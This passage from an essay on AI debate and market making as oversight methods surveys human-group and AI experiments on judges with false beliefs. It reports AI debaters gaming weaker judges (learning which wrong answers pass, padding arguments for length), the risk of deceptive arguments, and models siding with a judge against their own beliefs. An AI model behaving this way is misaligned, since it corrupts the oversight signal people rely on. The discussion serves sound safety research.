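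A commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that market making could match debate on difficult questions. In debate, the judge only has to say which of two arguments is better, but in market making the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. Suppose the task is to add 1,000 numbers and the judge can only check sums of two. In a debate, the opponent can keep pointing to the half of the list where the claimed total is wrong, reaching a sum the judge can check after about ten steps. In market making, the judge would need to see about a thousand sums.

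Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions, such as the total of each half. The commenter objected that the judge would then be trusting answers that nobody had checked, and that two wrong answers could support each other. This objection is especially important for shared errors, because if the predictor wrongly answers "50 litres" when asked about daily consumption, an adversary can cite that answer as evidence.

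The same commenter also questioned whether the process would stabilize. Once the predictor always gives the right answer, the adversary earns nothing, so it would do better to choose unpredictably which arguments to reveal. The predictor then couldn't tell what the judge will end up believing. Hubinger answered that an adversary isn't truly short-sighted if it takes into account how its habits affect earlier predictions. That is a fair point about the definition, but it leaves open whether ordinary training would produce a short-sighted adversary.

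Nobody seems to have tested this with the training that the proposal calls for. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that open-weight models can play both parts, but it left out the training and did not evaluate whether the method works. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu et al., 2025) tested a prompted version with sixteen models. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, another copy argued against it, and the first answered again. This repeated up to ten times, or until the first copy's last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

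The final answer was more accurate than the first in 58 of 80 combinations of a model and a test, and less accurate in the other 22. The Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each test, but OpenAI's two open-weight models lost accuracy in eight of their ten combinations. On TruthfulQA, 13 of the 16 models improved, and Llama 70B gained 17 points.

That suggests a copy can sometimes argue a model out of a common misconception. But Gho and colleagues did not include a version in which the model reconsidered without hearing any arguments, and Shu's experiment with code reviewers showed that a second look alone can change many answers. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies took part in good faith, and they acknowledge that an agent rewarded for moving a prediction may use deceptive arguments.

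### Assigned and sincere dissent in human groups

Management researchers have studied two ways of making a group question its assumptions. In devil's advocacy, someone criticizes the group's plan and the assumptions behind it. In dialectical inquiry, someone develops a rival plan from different assumptions, and the group debates both. Richard Cosier points out that only dialectical inquiry requires a specific alternative. A devil's advocate in the fuel debate could just say that nobody has measured consumption since the manual came out. In dialectical inquiry, someone would have to work out how long the fuel would last at, say, 80 litres a day, and argue for that answer.

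Groups using either method have usually made better strategic decisions than groups seeking consensus, as in a 1986 comparison by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan. To find out why, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's recommendations and assumptions with the average of what its members produced individually. Groups using either method did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarize past research as showing that both methods also work better than relying on an expert without any conflict.

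It is less clear which method is better. Cosier considered the field evidence for dialectical inquiry inconclusive and noted findings that devil's advocacy may be better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two business-game experiments, one with students and one with experienced managers, in which dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions than devil's advocacy or consensus. For AI debaters, the choice may depend on what the challenger knows. A challenger with no better figure than 50 litres can still ask for evidence, but any rival figure it invents may be just as wrong.

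Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that assigned dissent is less useful than sincere dissent, which is a problem for both methods. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of them. Each participant believed she was discussing a compensation case with other people, but the others' arguments were all preprogrammed. Two of the others agreed with her that compensation should be low. In some groups, another person argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both versions.

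People who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view, while sincere dissent did more to broaden their thinking. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed this up by counting and rating the solutions people proposed, and by varying whether participants knew what the devil's advocate really believed. Sincere dissent again did better. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't argue properly with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere dissenter can free others to disagree with a majority even when the dissenter is wrong.

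Since the arguments were the same, the difference must have come from how people received them. The designer doesn't have to tell an AI judge whether the challenge was assigned, and a judge who looks up the fuel log will find 80 litres whatever the challenger's motives. A more direct solution is to give the challenger documents that the debaters haven't seen, so that it may come to disagree sincerely. All of this extrapolates from studies of people, and language models may respond differently to assigned dissent. The studies also dealt with business strategy and compensation, where a group can't simply look up the answer.

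### Where the procedure can fail

The procedure begins with a list of premises, so it can't find one that nobody thinks to state. Alice and Bob both assume that only the station draws fuel from the tank. If a neighbouring workshop is also connected to the tank, their answers are too high, but neither would list "no workshop is connected" as a premise.

A partial remedy is to reconstruct the missing premises from the argument. "2,000 litres divided by 50 litres a day is 40 days" only works if nothing else leaves the tank, and a model asked to fill in the missing step might well state that premise. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a standard record that lists, for each claim, the evidence, the hidden link between the two, what could defeat the claim, and what evidence is missing. They make no claim about how well it performs. A designer can measure the problem by planting unstated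 false premises in test questions and counting how many the model identifies.

Market making avoids the list, since its adversary can say anything that moves the prediction. But it can't use an objection that the adversary never thinks of. Even then, if debaters that use different methods give different answers, the disagreement may reveal that something is wrong.

Listing the premise that needs challenging doesn't help if the challenger believes it too. Chang and Chang argue that when a model checks itself, it samples from closely related distributions of text, so its agreement with itself may reflect the model rather than the world. The small gains from refutation on TruthfulQA support this worry.

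But a challenger can attack a premise without disbelieving it. It only has to ask how anyone knows the station burns 50 litres a day and what observation would show otherwise. Chang and Chang also expect an adversarial role to bring out responses the model would rarely give unprompted. Both replies depend on step 5, because a good question exposes the error only if someone then reads the log. If no record exists and the judge also trusts the manual, the challenge will probably fail.

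The opposite danger is that a challenger who must always attack will produce false objections to true premises. Let $f$ be the share of challenged premises that are false, $h$ the chance that the judge upholds a challenge to a false premise, and $e$ the chance that the judge upholds a challenge to a true one. If the judge's ruling decides the matter, correct rejections outnumber mistaken ones only when

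$$f\,h>(1-f)\,e.$$

Suppose 5% of the challenged premises are false, and the judge upholds 80% of the challenges to false premises and 10% of the challenges to true ones. In 1,000 challenges, the procedure would remove 40 false premises and 95 true ones. To remove more false premises than true ones, the judge would have to uphold less than about 4% of the challenges to true premises. Training could make that rate harder to achieve, just as it taught the critic in an earlier experiment to condemn every solution.

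One option is to let the challenger report, without losing reward, that it found no good objection. Another is to penalize failed challenges, but that again depends on the judge recognizing them. The most useful change is probably to have an upheld challenge trigger a check instead of overturning the premise. In the same 1,000 debates, someone would then have to look up 135 premises, including 40 of the 50 false ones. The other 95 premises are true and would pass the check if the record is accurate, though checking them would take some time.

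## When the judge shares the assumption

A challenge to the 50-litre figure succeeds only if the judge accepts the fuel log as better evidence than the manual. If the judge has relied on the manual for years and doesn't trust the log, a debater who knows the right figure may do better by keeping quiet about it.

### Why debaters come to agree with the judge

Suppose Alice and Bob both know the true consumption, and each chooses to argue from either 50 or 80 litres a day. If they use the same figure, each wins half the time. If they use different figures, the one who says 80 litres wins with probability $q$. The table shows Alice's chance of winning.

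| | Bob says 50 litres | Bob says 80 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says 50 litres | $1/2$ | $1-q$ |
| Alice says 80 litres | $q$ | $1/2$ |

If $q$ is 0.3, Alice does better arguing for 50 litres whatever Bob does. Her chance of winning is 0.5 rather than 0.3 if Bob argues for 50, and 0.7 rather than 0.5 if he argues for 80. The same is true for Bob, so the only equilibrium is for both to argue for the wrong figure. This can happen without collusion or a blind spot in either debater, because training strengthens whatever wins, and agreeing with this judge wins more often. If $q$ is above one half, the same reasoning leads both to 80 litres. The outcome therefore depends on whether an honest debater can change this judge's mind more than half the time while an opponent argues back.

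Rewarding debaters for exposing false premises doesn't solve the problem, because the judge decides who gets the reward. A judge who trusts the manual might even penalize the debater who brings up the log.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that language models tend to choose the judge's side over their own, even without such training. They first recorded what four models believed about 145 subjective questions, such as moral dilemmas. They then described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it, and asked the model which side it preferred to defend. Because these questions have no agreed answers, the experiment does not show how often this tendency would lead a debate to the wrong answer.

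Training can make a model better at exploiting a judge's errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems using a fixed, weaker AI judge. Without an opposing critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned which wrong solutions the judge would accept. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

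The critic in that experiment got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, so it always had a reason to attack errors the judge was inclined to accept. Debaters who are free to choose their answers don't have that reason. But the critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early runs without word limits, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though they also kept the critic from explaining some points properly. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

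### Belief bias and the remedies of 2018

Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument by Bob could convince a human who already believes Alice's false opening statement. They worried about belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by prior beliefs instead of its logic. They expected debate to work once judges are good enough, but didn't know whether people are good enough. They also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the bias, which would help only if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

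They suggested five remedies:

1. Take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges.
2. Give more weight to better judges, identified by separate tests or by comparison with a stronger signal such as a majority vote.
3. Improve the conditions or instructions. In one study they cite, people scored higher on science tests when the instructions directed them to what is known instead of what they believe.
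4. Find out which questions people can't judge with confidence.
5. Train judges, or let them improve with practice.

A majority vote among judges reinforces a false belief they share, just as a vote among debaters does. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible three-member juries from its five best AI judges. The best jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

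Weighting judges by their agreement with the majority would be worse still, because it would penalize the one judge who knows about the 80 litres. Separate tests avoid this. Irving and colleagues cite a finding that people who can think of alternative versions of a premise show less belief bias, and a designer could test judges for that ability without knowing anything about fuel.

### Letting Bob overrule some of the judge's answers

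Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate that tolerates some false beliefs in the judge. He assumes that the debate breaks a claim down into smaller questions, which a human answers. The human may be wrong on a small fraction $\epsilon$ of questions, and nobody needs to know which ones. If $H(x)$ is the human's answer to question $x$, and $\mu$ is a distribution of questions, the assumption is

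$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[\,H(x)\text{ is wrong}\,]\le\epsilon.$$

The debate then has an extra rule:

1. Alice defends a claim, and Bob tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses a classifier $R$ that marks the questions on which he rejects the human's answer. It may mark at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the questions in $\mu$.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.
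4. Alice wins only if her argument survives these changes.

Suppose Alice's claim is false and only looks true because of the human's errors. Those errors affect at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the questions, so Bob may mark exactly those and supply the right answers. Alice then faces a human who makes no mistakes, and she loses if debate works with such a human. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can therefore win only if she has an argument that withstands any errors of this size.

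Bob rewrites the answer because Alice's case depends on it. He doesn't have to persuade the judge that the manual is wrong, or even believe that it is. This makes the proposal unusually well suited to cases where the debaters and the judge all accept the same assumption.

For example, let $\epsilon=0.01$, and suppose Alice claims that the fuel will last 30 days. Her argument depends on one human judgment: that the manual's consumption figure is right for this station. If that question makes up 0.4% of $\mu$, Bob can mark it and change the answer to "no", which makes Alice's argument fail.

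Suppose she claims the fuel will run out within 30 days. This is true, because 2,000 litres last 25 days at 80 litres a day. She has five sources: the fuel log, a flow meter, delivery records, dipstick readings and the generator's running hours. The human decides separately whether each one shows consumption above 67 litres a day, the rate that would empty the tank in 30 days. Under the rules, the majority of these decisions settles the claim.

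If each of these five questions also makes up 0.4% of $\mu$, Bob can reverse two answers (0.8%) but not three (1.2%). Three of the five answers still support Alice, so she wins. But if all five answers depended on one further judgment, such as whether the station's records are genuine, Bob could change that judgment and win.

The rule can also defeat true claims, because it separates robust arguments from fragile ones, and some true claims have only fragile arguments. If the fuel log were Alice's only evidence, Bob could reverse the answer about the log, and her claim would fail even though it is true.

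### Cliff, a snapshot of Bob

Bob's classifier has to cover every question the debate might reach, which is far too many to list. If he decided case by case instead, he could reject whatever Alice relied on, and nobody could tell whether he would have stayed within his 1%. Irving solves this by using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the classifier.

1. Show Bob the question under debate, then save a snapshot of his internal state. This is Cliff.
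2. Ask Cliff about a sample of questions from $\mu$, to check that he doesn't reject too many.
3. Run the debate. Whenever it needs a human answer, ask Cliff whether to reject it. If he does, Bob sets the answer.
4. Restore Cliff from the snapshot each time, so that earlier questions can't influence him.

This keeps the rejections consistent. Because Cliff's choices are fixed before the debate begins, Alice can also know what he will reject and build her case on other answers.

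The drawback is that Cliff must have thought through much of the debate in advance, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building him up as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how. Different branches of the argument can lead to the same questions, so the designer can't simply give each branch its own share of the rejections.

### What the error limit assumes

The 1% limit means little until the designer says which questions it refers to. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that trained debaters end up asking. Debaters might steer towards strange questions that make up less than 1% of the normal ones and that people usually get wrong, so good judgment on normal questions doesn't make the debate safe.

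Neither choice of $\mu$ removes the difficulty. If $\mu$ consists of normal questions, Bob may be able to reject every answer to the strange ones, in which case Alice can't prove anything that depends on them. If $\mu$ consists of the questions that debaters ask, the designer can identify them by observing the trained debaters, but must then assume that people answer 99% of them correctly, which may be false.

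Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could choose $\epsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human's. Irving replied that in some cases a team with more expertise and time could provide better answers, which would give some idea of the error rate if $\mu$ is known. Otherwise, the designer could raise $\epsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little, though Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

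The first reply works for mistakes that come from haste or lack of skill. It doesn't work if the expert team learned the 50-litre figure from the same manual, unless the team measures it. Under the second reply, the designer sets $\epsilon$ according to how much error debate can tolerate. If people are wrong on 3% of questions but debate becomes useless above 1%, the designer will set $\epsilon$ near 1% and the guarantee won't hold.

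Wei Dai also worried that Bob's allowance might be too generous. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program and $\mu$ covers all programs equally, Bob can reject every answer relevant to that program and still use little of his allowance. The fuel example has the same weakness. If each of Alice's five questions made up 0.01% of $\mu$ instead of 0.4%, Bob could reverse all five answers, which together would make up only 0.05% of $\mu$. Irving's replies didn't address this.

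Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Manipulation is especially difficult to handle because a debater could cause new errors during the debate instead of exploiting a fixed set.

If the debaters have limited computing power, Bob can reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. Irving thinks the approach may still provide some protection, but isn't confident. Errors from one false belief may be relatively easy for Bob to cover, since "every answer that relies on the manual" is a short description. Scattered mistakes with no pattern would be much harder.

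In a separate comment, Irving explains why he considers systematic human error a big issue. Debate is a shortcut through a much larger computation that would follow every branch of the argument. If people are biased, that full computation may already give unsafe answers, however well the debaters play. He gives safety research as an example, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

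### Can a debate change the judge's mind?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who began with false beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. Before and after the debate, the judges, 507 people and several AI models, chose the statement they thought was correct. About half of the people started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed.

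The researchers assigned each debater a statement and didn't reveal what the judge believed. They also worried that models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to argue consistently from a general stance. For example, a debater defending a false statement about supersonic policy had to maintain throughout that supersonic aircraft never existed.

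The researchers wrote a false belief into some AI judges' instructions but not others'. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, about half with a false belief | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no belief supplied | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no belief supplied | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2, false belief supplied | 16.7% | 5.6% |
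| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief supplied | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, false belief supplied | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The improvement for people was statistically significant. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the adviser group happened to start much higher than the debate group, and the gap of about 9 points between their final scores could easily be chance in groups this small. Debate seems to have helped people here, but they still chose wrongly more than 40% of the time.

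AI judges given a false belief mostly kept it, and two of the three in the table became less accurate. In terms of the earlier game, $q$ was far below one half for these judges, so debaters trained to win their approval would learn to repeat the falsehood. The experiment couldn't show this because its debaters had fixed positions and weren't trained. The supplied beliefs are also imperfect substitutes for real ones. The judges were told to answer from a given perspective but to revise it for good reasons, and some may have kept the false belief only because they were following the first part of that instruction.

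The experiment also tested the 2018 idea of using several judges. When people voted after reading the debate, group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When their votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting brought no significant gain for AI judges, and neither did increasing the panel from three to seven. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

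Discussion could also spread a false belief within a panel. In groups of three copies of the same model, the only judge with a true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with a false belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models reversed this pattern, and in groups of seven their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. But the mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

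Elasky and colleagues also found that in 14 of 20 test conditions, at least 70% of AI judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. Such judges are particularly likely to accept a plausible shared error.

### Biases that favour either side

Some biases depend on how a debater presents an argument rather than on what the judge believes. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, heavier in jargon, logically flawed, or built around an early claim meant to anchor the judge's thinking.

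These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The effect of any one technique was too uncertain to establish. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect.

Since these techniques work for both sides, two trained debaters would probably both use them, and the advantages might roughly cancel. But a judge's belief in the manual always helps whichever debater defends the manual's figure. The two problems can also combine, because a debater can defend a popular falsehood at length and in jargon.

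Only 30% of the judges correctly identified the side with the rewritten arguments. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% vs. 41%), but each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the difference may come from the stories. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This suggests that directing judges to the evidence could help, but better judges may simply have been more likely to look for it.

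Having the judge look things up doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 people assessed GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They knew that the model was usually right and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. Some wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support for its answer.

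Overall, they were right 73% to 74% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Half of them also received research questions written by the model, but these didn't improve their accuracy. Recchia and colleagues didn't test a debate of several turns, where an opponent might have pointed to the missing evidence. Still, a judge who trusts the manual shouldn't be the one to check it. It would be safer to ask someone who hasn't heard the debate to read the fuel log and report the daily consumption.
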